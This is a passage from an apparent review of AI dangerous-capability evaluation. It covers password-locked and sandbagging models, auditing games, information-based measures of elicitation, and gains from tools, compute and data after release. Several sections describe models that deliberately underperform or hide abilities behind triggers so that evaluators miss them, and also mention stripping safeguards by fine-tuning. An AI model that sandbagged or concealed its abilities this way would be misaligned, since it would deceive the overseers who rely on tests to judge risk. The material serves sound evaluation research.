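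In their Llama data, the 405B model scores 0.03 and the 3B model 0.02 with safeguards intact, so they look about equally harmless. Without safeguards, they score 0.68 and 0.47. If a developer reported only the scores with safeguards, readers would learn about its refusal training but almost nothing about the models' capabilities.

If a model scores low both with and without safeguards, the developer can begin to argue that it is unable to do the task. If it scores low only with safeguards, the safety case depends on those safeguards, so the case may work for a hosted model but not for one with open weights.

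Publishing the results of tests run without safeguards could help malicious users identify which models are most worth stripping of their safeguards. A developer could limit this risk by publishing a summary and giving the details to a government evaluator. OpenAI showed that such tests are feasible when it tested a version of gpt-oss trained not to refuse requests before releasing the model.

### Abilities hidden behind a password

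Refusals are easy to see in a transcript, but concealed abilities are harder to study because researchers usually don't know what a model could do if it tried. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding abilities themselves. They trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could then judge any other method of recovering the ability against the model's score with the password.

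They did this for programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Then they tried to recover the abilities by fine-tuning without the password. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution.

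Training on examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, often even when the researchers had locked different areas with different passwords. But training on a subject they had never locked was not very effective. If testers train a model only on tasks where it was already doing its best, they may fail to recover a concealed ability.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below their true ability, however many examples they were trained on. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions from such a test.

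Reinforcement learning with no demonstrations, which rewarded the model for each correct answer, recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics, because the model being imitated was so bad at it that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the hidden abilities harder to recover by adding circuit-breaking, which trains a model's internal activity as well as its answers to differ when the password is absent. They tested on WMDP and on APPS, a set of programming problems.

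Prompting worked on the multiple-choice questions for both kinds of locked model, and combinations of techniques worked better than single ones. Activation steering, in which testers push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it runs, did not work. On the programming problems, only fine-tuning and anti-refusal training restored the circuit-broken models' ability. This is a problem for developers who rely on prompts, because the dangerous tasks they worry about resemble open-ended programming more than multiple-choice questions. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can do it.

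*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a more recent method that tries to do without correct demonstrations. It compares a locked model's internal activity in its ordinary state with its activity after testers have supplied the start of a response, which partly restores the ability. The comparison identifies components that may be responsible for the concealment. It deliberately avoids using the password, because a tester who knew the password would not need the method.

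### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

Password-locked models stand in for models that sandbag. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could spot sandbagging when they didn't know what they were looking for. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless a trigger was present. The other three were honest, though two of those had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

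The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar underperformed across many tasks. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, and was triggered by a change from four-space to two-space indentation in the list of available tools.

The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the honest models was sandbagging, and they reported that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. They then had another 80 hours, during which they could also train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

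Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. This hardly matters for an inability argument, because a developer needs to know how well the model performs after training, not whether the earlier failure was deliberate.

The results depended heavily on the training task. Neither anti-refusal training nor demonstrations of tasks on which the models already performed normally removed the sandbagging. The investigators ran out of time before they could train Oak on a capture-the-flag exercise, and they wrongly lowered their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. Hofstätter and colleagues had found that anti-refusal training did recover hidden programming ability, but a test team can't assume that a model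 that no longer refuses is performing at its full ability.

These results are encouraging for testers who can fine-tune, but they come from artificial cases. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform because of goals they picked up in training. Their main game included only two sandbagging models, both built from the same base model, and used tasks with clear right answers. Greenblatt and colleagues found in a toy model that abilities locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as abilities locked afterwards, though still not much.

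### Measuring whether training revealed or taught an ability

The number of examples is a poor measure of how much training a model received, because one worked solution may carry more information than hundreds of single-letter answers. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead measures the size of the change to the model. In its experiments, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Modern models have billions of parameters, so a change this small can't plausibly contain a whole new skill.

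Ward, Riechers and Shai found something similar in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A rank-one change, about the simplest that can be made to a matrix of weights, recovered 73–90% of the benchmark performance that full training gave Qwen-2.5-32B. Much of what looked like a new reasoning ability seems to have been latent in the original model.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information the model takes from its training data. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

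$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

$\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)$ is the model's loss on the correct answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$, measured just before it trains on that example. If the model gave the correct answer a probability $p$, the loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new questions. The sum therefore adds up how much higher the model's loss was during training than at the end.

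Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, so each answer carries 2 bits of surprise. After 1,000 training examples, both give the correct answer a 90% probability, or about 0.15 bits. One model improved all at once after its first example, so its EDL is about 1.85 bits. The other improved steadily over all 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 925 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the second model took in 500 times as much information from training. It probably learned the ability from the examples, whereas the first model probably had it already.

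One example can have such a large effect if it only has to show the model what kind of answer the task calls for. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could be answered with "4" or "A simple addition problem". A model that can already add needs only to learn which of these is wanted.

They also describe how each additional example contributes less than the last when training brings out an existing ability. When training teaches a new ability, the contribution per example may rise at first, because the model has to see many separate pieces of knowledge before it can combine them. In their experiments, when they first taught a model a component skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, the main task needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information, and the learning pattern changed from teaching to elicitation. When they shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to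 nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn.

*Bits That Count* develops this approach in further experiments on tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. In many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best performance, but teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

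For an open-weight release, low EDL on a dangerous task would be a serious warning, because it suggests that people with few resources could elicit the ability. High EDL is more reassuring, but it measures the information the model absorbs, not the cost of obtaining it, and a large training set may be free to download. The pre-teaching experiment also shows that the boundary can move. Someone could first teach a model several harmless component skills, after which the dangerous skill would take far less training.

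EDL depends on the training procedure, so comparisons have to use the same one. The analysis covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Learning an answer format can also look like learning a skill unless researchers score only the answer itself. Donoway and colleagues leave open whether EDL could predict the highest performance a model might reach, and an inability argument depends most on that maximum.

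### When fine-tuning misses an ability

Fine-tuning worked well in these experiments partly because the researchers had good demonstrations and knew which task to train on. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines cases where those conditions fail. Most of these cases can arise even when the model doesn't resist training.

Training a model to copy human demonstrations may lower its performance if people do the task worse than the model could by itself, and people who grade the model's attempts may fail to recognise a good one. Redwood Research expects careful effort to delay this problem, since a person can spend a week preparing or judging something that a model produces in five minutes.

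A model may also do best with strategies that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to imitate the experts might give up an approach that suits it better. Reinforcement learning can find such strategies, but only if the model tries them, and there may be too many possible strategies to search.

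Testers may have too few demonstrations to train on, because experts are expensive and demonstrating a dangerous task can itself be hazardous. With few tasks, testers may also train on the wrong ones. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is in the test half, training doesn't address the underperformance. Oak's narrow underperformance on capture-the-flag exercises was a real example of this.

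Rare failures are hard to remove for a related reason. If a model underperforms on one task in a thousand, correcting this barely improves the average that training optimises. Leaving such failures in place is acceptable when the developer cares only about average performance, but not when a single success could cause serious harm.

This kind of training may fail to bring out some abilities. A future model might learn over weeks of use, storing what it learns in its working memory rather than its weights. Testers couldn't easily train it to display this ability, and short tests wouldn't reveal it. Redwood Research also discusses models that interfere with their own training, but treats this as speculative and likely to require very advanced abilities.

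Testers can reduce several of these risks by combining methods. Greenblatt and colleagues found that supervised training on medium-quality demonstrations, followed by reinforcement learning, often gave good results in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

### A limit on what behaviour can prove

Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that behavioural tests alone can't show that an uncooperative model is unable to tell two things apart. Barnett and Thiergart's objection was about incomplete elicitation, and Mahran adds a limit that lies in the evaluator.

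An examiner who tests a student's colour vision with cards can establish that the student sees every difference the examiner sees, but not that the student sees no others. If the examiner can't distinguish red from green, a student with full colour vision can answer as though they were the same, and the examiner will never find out. If the examiner can distinguish blue from yellow, testing both colours will reveal a student who can't, because that student has to give the same answer for both.

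Mahran generalises this to AI models. If a model can draw every distinction that a weaker model draws, it can in principle reproduce the weaker model's behaviour exactly. An evaluator who looks only at behaviour could not tell the two models apart, however many questions they asked. A safety case that relies on behaviour alone to show inability must therefore assume the model cooperates.

The proof has limited application in practice because it shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that any real model could work out how to produce it. It also assumes that a model carries no memory from one question to the next. Finally, it concerns a model's ability to make the distinctions a task requires. A model can't do the task without that ability, but it may have the ability and still be incompetent.

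The theorem also treats a fine-tuned model as a new agent, so it doesn't rule out ending the concealment through training. Cedar imitated a weaker model well enough to withstand the investigators' prompts and transcript analysis, but fine-tuning on one demonstration restored its performance. The fine-tuned version could in principle also be concealing something, and further behavioural tests could not rule this out. So far, the evidence on whether this is likely comes mostly from models that researchers deliberately locked.

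Testers who have a model's weights can examine its internal activity as well as its behaviour. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that probes, which look for signs of deception in that activity, correctly pointed to one of the sandbagging models but also raised false alarms on models with harmless habits. Mahran shows that a probe that merges different internal states can reveal a distinction the model makes but can't prove that the model doesn't make one.

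### How much concealment matters for human misuse

Concealment is central to fears that an AI system will pursue its own goals, because the system might underperform in tests and then use its abilities after release. When the concern is misuse by people, a hidden ability matters only if they can find some way to make the model use it.

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. One is to estimate what human adversaries could get from a model by prompting it, training it or building tools around it. The other is to estimate what the model might do on its own when its circumstances change. For the first purpose, developers can compare the test team's labour and skill with the adversaries'. If an attacker can restore an ability with one demonstration, a competent test team can do the same, whether or not the model was sandbagging.

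This makes concealment a smaller problem for misuse, but an attacker could still obtain an ability that testers missed. The attacker may know a trigger that the testers don't. Taylor and colleagues warn that bad actors could deliberately train models to defeat dangerous-capability tests, and a developer or insider who did this could share the trigger with chosen users. A model might also underperform only when a prompt looks like a test. Users, including malicious ones, would then get its full ability without doing anything special.

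An attacker may also have better demonstrations than the developer. Fine-tuning restored Cedar's and Oak's performance when the demonstrations came from the task on which they were underperforming, but not when they came from other tasks. A developer testing for biological risks will often train on safe proxy tasks, because producing correct solutions to the dangerous ones would itself be hazardous. A state weapons programme may already have those solutions.

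For misuse, whether the model refused a task or concealed its ability therefore matters less than the quality of the testers' training data. A developer can fine-tune the model on each proxy task, report the highest score regardless of why the model failed earlier, and list the dangerous tasks for which the testers had no demonstrations. The model may score low on those tasks even if it can do them, because the testers had no way to elicit the ability.

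## What tools, computing time and new data can add after release

Testers can correctly measure what a model does in their own tests and still underestimate what other people will get from it. An attacker may give the model more time on each problem, connect it to better software or supply data that the testers lacked. Goemans, Altman and colleagues call the resulting improvements non-model gains, because they don't come from a better base model, and divide them into inference gain, systems gain and asset gain. In the inability claim set out earlier, these gains make up much of $g$, the amount that somebody else could add to the testers' best score.

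Tools, computing time and new data are often added together. An AI agent that looks for software flaws, for example, may need tools for examining code and enough computing time to examine a lot of it. But the three differ in what they cost and who can obtain them, so a developer has to estimate each separately.

### Inference gain

Inference means running a trained model, and inference gain is the improvement from using more computing power at that stage. A model can use the extra power sequentially, by reasoning for longer or revising its answer, or in parallel, by producing many answers from which a person, a program or the model itself selects one. Both approaches work because language models are usually better at judging solutions than at producing them. Goemans and colleagues note that extra inference did little for earlier models. Reinforcement learning made it much more effective,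 and the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 depend on it.

In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches. In their main experiments, the model first writes 16 solutions to a problem. It then receives random groups of four and writes an improved solution from each group, until it has 16 new ones. After ten rounds, the method picks one of the final solutions at random. Nobody tells the model which solutions are correct, and its weights never change. The method works because a solution with the wrong answer may still contain correct steps that the model can reuse.

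The experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, and compared the method with a vote that takes the most common of many answers.

| Test | Single answer | Vote | Recursive self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-25 (competition mathematics) | 43.9% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | 27.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 (programming) | 49.6% | – | 56.7% |
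| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

With these gains, the small model matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini at its high-effort setting. It had to generate about 160 answers per question instead of one. That is practical for someone with a single problem, but takes a lot of computing time for a test team with thousands of questions.

The method added 29 points on AIME-25 but fewer than six on the knowledge test. More computing time can help a model reason with what it knows, but it can't supply facts the model never learned.

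Venkatraman and colleagues also found that the method's accuracy approached, but did not exceed, the share of questions on which at least one solution in the group was correct. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts. The chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is $1-0.8^{16}$, or 97%. If the model succeeds on only 1% of attempts, the chance is 15%. Inference gain of this kind can turn an unreliable ability into a reliable one, but it adds much less where the model almost never succeeds. A developer can estimate this upper limit by sampling many attempts, but an attacker who samples more will have a higher limit.

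How well an inference method works also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. When Venkatraman and colleagues trained the model with ordinary reinforcement learning and then applied their method, it did worse than the untrained model on four of five tests. When they instead trained it to combine solutions, it did better than the untrained model on four of the five. Testers who choose the best fine-tuned model before looking for the best inference method could therefore miss the best combination.

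#### How much computing time a cyber test needs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured inference gain on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, counting computing time in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Models needed at least 10 million tokens per task to solve about 8% of the tasks, and up to 50 million for some. The latest models improved further with more than 100 million. On public software engineering tasks, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25%. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular conclude that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

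AISI sometimes uses small budgets itself to compare how long a task different models can handle. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a result. AISI acknowledges that these conditions understate what the models can do. When it allowed 100 million tokens in a simulated network, it still expected performance to improve with more. A capped test can still rank models fairly, but a low score on one is weak evidence of inability.

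Extra computing time doesn't help on every task. *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, reports that every model AISI tested on the medical benchmark HealthBench stopped improving within the standard budget. AISI explains that more computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little where feedback is missing or slow. If so, inability arguments about cyberattacks must allow for larger gains from extra computing time than arguments about laboratory work, where a result may take days. The HealthBench finding supports this only indirectly, because the benchmark doesn't test laboratory work.

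The same study found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a human expert would take, following a power law. A fixed token budget therefore makes long tasks look harder for the model than they are. But large budgets are expensive. Kapoor and colleagues report that Anthropic spent about $20,000 on one experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler. No test team can spend that much on each of hundreds of tasks, but an attacker may need to succeed at only one. This is one reason to base test budgets on what particular attackers could afford.

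### Systems gain

Systems gain comes from what people build around a model or add to it after its standard training, such as tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. A scaffold helps partly by showing the model when a program it wrote has crashed, so the model can try something else.

Goemans and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google system that combined a language model with tools including a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. They also cite a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025. They accept that most systems built on leading models don't advance what AI can do. But anyone can copy one that does once its design is published.

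#### What METR found

The nonprofit evaluator METR (2024) compared gains from elicitation with the gain from a better model on 195 tasks in areas such as programming, system administration and question answering. In a simple scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks after pretraining alone. OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4, which had received further training, succeeded on 30% in a scaffold of the same design. METR then improved the tools and prompts and added a second model, which it had trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, to choose among eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

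OpenAI's further training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR's most elaborate agent gained from running on GPT-4 instead of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results suggest that competent basic training matters a great deal and that further improvement is harder. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that METR's 2024 work found differences from elicitation to be much larger than differences between model versions, which is a stronger claim than these results support. In this experiment, the largest elicitation gain was about the same size as the gain from the model upgrade, and METR's own additions were smaller.

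METR also expected that its results could be improved substantially. It could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and thought full access to the weights might produce much better results. People who download an open model have full access to its weights.

Two years later, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether commercial coding agents would outperform METR's own, more general scaffolds. It compared time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each scaffold gave the longer time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

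Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the estimate. AISI's cyber results show that this won't hold for every kind of task. METR also ran the commercial agents without a human user, although their developers had designed them mainly for people who check the work as it proceeds. GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help even though no user was present.

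#### Why the measured gains differ so much

*Agents are under-elicited*, a case study of optimisation tasks, found a much larger effect, with general-purpose prompts and scaffolds roughly doubling the agents' scores. By default, the agents stopped early. In one comparison, they used an average of 2,600 labels, the resource the tasks limited, and scored 0.47. With the improved prompts and scaffold, they used 9,800 and scored 0.85.

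Differences in the starting setup probably explain much of the gap between these results. METR's 2026 experiment compared one competent scaffold with another, whereas the optimisation study compared default behaviour with an attempt to improve it. The rise from 5% to 71% on CyberSecEval 2, described earlier, also began from a poor setup. A developer that has tested only a default scaffold should therefore allow for a large systems gain. One that has spent weeks improving its scaffold on practice tasks can argue for a smaller allowance, particularly if it has also fine-tuned the model for the dangerous task. OpenAI did such fine-tuning for gpt-oss and found only small gains in cyber.

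Fine-tuning can increase the benefit a model gets from computing time. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports further training of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. After 30 training steps, its average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems rose from 21% to 66%, and its average output grew from about 3,500 to 15,900 tokens. By step 50 the outputs were longer still, but accuracy had stopped rising. The model's separate thinking mode was switched off during the tests, so some of the gain may be an ability it could already show in that mode. Either way, testing the original model with thinking mode off would have missed most of what a short period of training could bring out.

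Training data can also come from other AI systems. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that fine-tuning a weaker open model on the outputs of stronger models can improve its performance on dangerous tasks. An inability claim meant to last therefore has to account for stronger models that other companies release later.

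### Asset gain

Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developers and testers could not obtain. Goemans and colleagues give as examples government expertise in nuclear physics or stealth technology, specialised equipment, and classified data such as non-public information on pathogens. The model has general skill, and the asset supplies what it lacks, such as a fact, worked examples or a realistic place to practise. Such assets could matter most for the knowledge-heavy tasks on which extra computing time did little.

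Nobody outside the institutions that hold these assets can easily measure the gain, and Goemans and colleagues do not measure it directly. They rely on an analogy with specialised public data, which has improved models as much as multiplying pretraining compute by about 1,000. That figure comes from mathematics benchmarks, where many relevant papers were available and answers were easy to check. It shows that the right data can greatly improve performance in a narrow subject, but it is not an estimate for weapons work.

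Only a few actors hold restricted assets, which limits the problem. A developer whose safety case concerns novices can reasonably leave out classified weapons data. If the case covers states, the developer could ask a national security agency to run tests with its own material. Goemans and colleagues warn that such results would be hard to generalise because each collection of assets is different. They consider inference gain the most promising to forecast because researchers have begun to find regular trends in it. They consider systems gain harder to extrapolate. Even the current size of asset gain is difficult to establish.

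### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten-point gains on a mathematics test and a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare such improvements, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses each one as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement.

Suppose a developer trains a model with compute $C$, and an enhancement such as a new tool raises its score from $p$ to $p^*$. Let $C'$ be the compute needed to train a model that scores $p^*$ without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is then

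$$\mathrm{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

If the enhanced model matches an ordinary one trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5. The definition assumes the developer uses training compute as efficiently as possible in both cases.

Davidson and colleagues used results from published papers and did no experiments of their own. They usually calculated a lower bound on the gain by finding a small enhanced model that outperformed a larger ordinary one. For example, Toolformer's developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so its gain on those tests was above 20. On translation it gained almost nothing, despite having a translation tool.

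Another estimate of the gain used the trend in scores as training compute increased. An improved method for checking solutions raised a mathematics score by 8 points, while using 200 times as much training compute had raised it by 20. If each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points, the improved method had the same effect as multiplying training compute by $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

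Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes research findings of improvements comparable to increasing training compute "between five and twenty times". That is the typical range, but 20 is not a maximum. Fine-tuning for these enhancements typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. The increase in compute needed to run the model afterwards ranged from none to 100 times as much or more.

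The largest gains came from specialised data and from training models to follow instructions. When researchers fine-tuned a model on cleaned scientific papers and took the most common of many answers, the improvement on two mathematics benchmarks was equivalent to using more than 2,000 times as much compute. On two easier benchmarks, the equivalent was around 6 to 12 times. A trend-based calculation for one of the mathematics benchmarks gave 1.2 million times, and Davidson and colleagues describe some of these estimates as implausibly high. Estimates can become very large when ordinary scaling barely improves a score, because matching even a modest improvement would then take a huge amount of compute.

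The estimates could also be biased because researchers may choose benchmarks on which their technique looks good, and because many of the models had not used their training compute efficiently. The gain from an enhancement can also change with the size of the model. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining several enhancements, so a developer shouldn't assume that a fivefold gain from one technique and a tenfold gain from another would together give a fiftyfold gain.

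The estimates also cover techniques from 2020 to 2023. Some of these, such as step-by-step reasoning and basic tool use, are now standard, so a recent model's test scores may already include their benefits. Applying the full range of 5 to 20 to such a score could count those benefits twice. The 2023 range also doesn't show whether newer techniques are better or worse. Later work by METR and AISI is more useful for setting an allowance because it compares specific scaffolds and token budgets on the same model.

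### A worked example in years of progress

Compute-equivalent gains are easier to interpret as years of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group Epoch AI with Google DeepMind, estimates how quickly algorithms improve. It combines results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, then uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability increases with training compute when the training method stays the same. It attributes the remaining improvement among leading models to better algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year.

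If compute requirements fall by a factor of $r$ each year, an enhancement with a gain of $G$ is worth

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln r}$$

years of algorithmic progress. At sixfold a year, a gain of 5 is worth $\ln 5/\ln 6$, or about 0.9 years, and a gain of 20 is worth about 1.7 years. An enhanced model would then perform roughly as well as an ordinary model that somebody trained with the same compute a year or two later.

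The result depends heavily on the rate. Ho and colleagues' estimates differed a good deal depending on which Llama family they used to measure the effect of compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Gain of 5 | Gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (from Llama 2) | 1.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 20 times (from Llama 3.1) | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |

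The full range is 1 to 50 times a year. A rate of 1 means algorithms aren't improving at all, so the conversion has no answer.

These figures are also in years of progress from algorithms alone. Leading models improve faster than that because developers keep increasing the compute they use. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, leading models gained about 0.55 units a year in total. Their central estimates imply that five times the compute adds about 0.27 units and 20 times adds about 0.50, so the same enhancements are worth about six and eleven months of progress at the pace of leading models.

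The two scales are only roughly comparable. A compute-equivalent gain usually describes performance on one benchmark, while Ho and colleagues measured general capability across many. An enhancement that helps with arithmetic may do nothing for chemistry. Their estimate of algorithmic progress also includes improvements in training after pretraining, such as those behind reasoning models, so it overlaps with the enhancements it is supposed to measure. They assumed that algorithms improve at the same rate at every scale of compute, because they had too little data to test whether that is true. A developer could use the conversion to judge whether a safety margin amounts to weeks or years, but not to conclude that a model will remain safe until a particular month.

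### Whether the base model sets the ceiling

Several of these measurements support the earlier objection that the base model still limits what scaffolds and extra computing can achieve. The accuracy of recursive self-aggregation could not exceed the share of questions that at least one attempt had answered correctly. METR's tools improved performance less than OpenAI's training did. Davidson and colleagues found that some enhancements work only in large enough models, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

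If the objection is right, it helps developers who argue from inability, because a model with a low enough ceiling would stay harmless whatever people built around it. But developers would have to show where the ceiling is, and their estimate could become outdated. A tester in 2023 could have found that extra inference helped a model little and concluded that it was near its limit. People who held the weights could later have trained the same model with the reinforcement learning methods behind reasoning models and made extra inference more useful.

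Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can reach dangerous outcomes even under a fixed ceiling. For example, suppose a dangerous task requires a score of 70. The best closed model scores 90, and its provider monitors how customers use it. An open model scores 45 until somebody publishes an inference method that raises its score to 73. The highest available score is still 90, but anyone who can download the open model and pay for the computing can now pass 70 without a provider watching. The score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME-25 rose by about as much, although solving competition problems isn't dangerous.

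The reply is convincing when the concern is how many people can reach a fixed level of ability, as with cyberattacks by novices. It matters less for a harm that would require more ability than any existing system has, since whether anyone can cause that harm depends on the highest ability a system can reach. It also doesn't show that gains from outside the base model are the main reason more people have access to capable AI, because small base models are improving too.

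Tools, computing time and new data can also produce larger gains on better base models. AISI found that newer models benefit more from larger token budgets than older ones, and Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more. A developer that measured a ten-point gain on its previous model can't assume that allowing for ten points will be enough for the next one.

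## Whose effort a test must match, and for how long

No test team can try every tool, data set and computing budget that other people might apply to a model. A developer can better defend its claim if it specifies the attacker, what resources that attacker has and how long the claim should hold. It chooses the budget $B$ and the date $T$ before testing starts. It then needs testers whose best result can serve as an estimate of the best that such an attacker could achieve.

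### Testers who stand in for attackers

Redwood Research calls this approach human-bounding elicitation. The developer tests the model with a bounding adversary, a team at least as dangerous as the attackers it worries about. The team fine-tunes the model and builds tools around it to get the highest score it can. If the team is at least as capable as the attackers, a score below the danger threshold supports a claim about what the attackers could do with the model, and not only about the versions the team built.

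To illustrate how to compare labour and skill, Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors who stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try, and are probably more skilled. They only have to get at least as far with the model as an isolated person would, not reach the limit of what it can do.

The comparison should also include computing power and data. On cyber tasks where models keep improving as they use more tokens, up to tens of millions, 100 contractors with little computing power could do worse than one attacker with a lot. The danger threshold also depends on what the attacker needs from the model. A state weapons programme could probably raise the model's score further than the contractors, but it already employs experts, so a model that would make a novice dangerous might add little to what the state can do. Tests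 therefore need a separate budget and danger threshold for each kind of attacker.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories' testers to at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". This requirement is in the part of the Code that covers the most severe risks, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

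Redwood Research doubts that any developer could produce a bounding adversary for "the entirety of the ML research community". The community is large, and one good idea from anyone in it may be enough. Suppose each researcher independently has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a method that pushes a model past the threshold. A team of 100 would have about a 10% chance of finding one, and a community of 5,000 more than 99%. Most of those researchers have no interest in weapons, but an attacker can use what they publish.

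Redwood Research points out that a test team of contractors can read the same papers on fine-tuning and scaffolding as lone terrorists, so the team can stay ahead of them without matching the whole research community. This works only while the team is still testing. If the team finishes before release, an attacker who downloads the model a year later can use methods published in the meantime, which the team could not have tried.

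### Fixed and changing deployments

Redwood Research calls a deployment stationary if the model and its environment stay fixed. Comparing testers with attackers is then fairly simple. Real deployments change because other people keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood Research suggests that developers treat a changing deployment as a series of stationary ones, testing under conditions at least as dangerous as current conditions and repeating the tests as methods improve.

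Repeated testing is a real safeguard for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model if its score gets too close to the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the website AI Lab Watch, goes further, calling biological, chemical and cyber misuse of hosted models relatively low-stakes on the grounds that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse does. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which come in all sizes and may leave traces in the provider's logs, but less convincing for biology, where the first successful misuse could be large.

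Hosted models could also begin to change by themselves. Goemans, Altman and colleagues discuss continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring knowledge after release, typically by updating its weights. Most current language models don't do this, but one that did could drift from the version the testers examined, even if nobody outside the company modified it.

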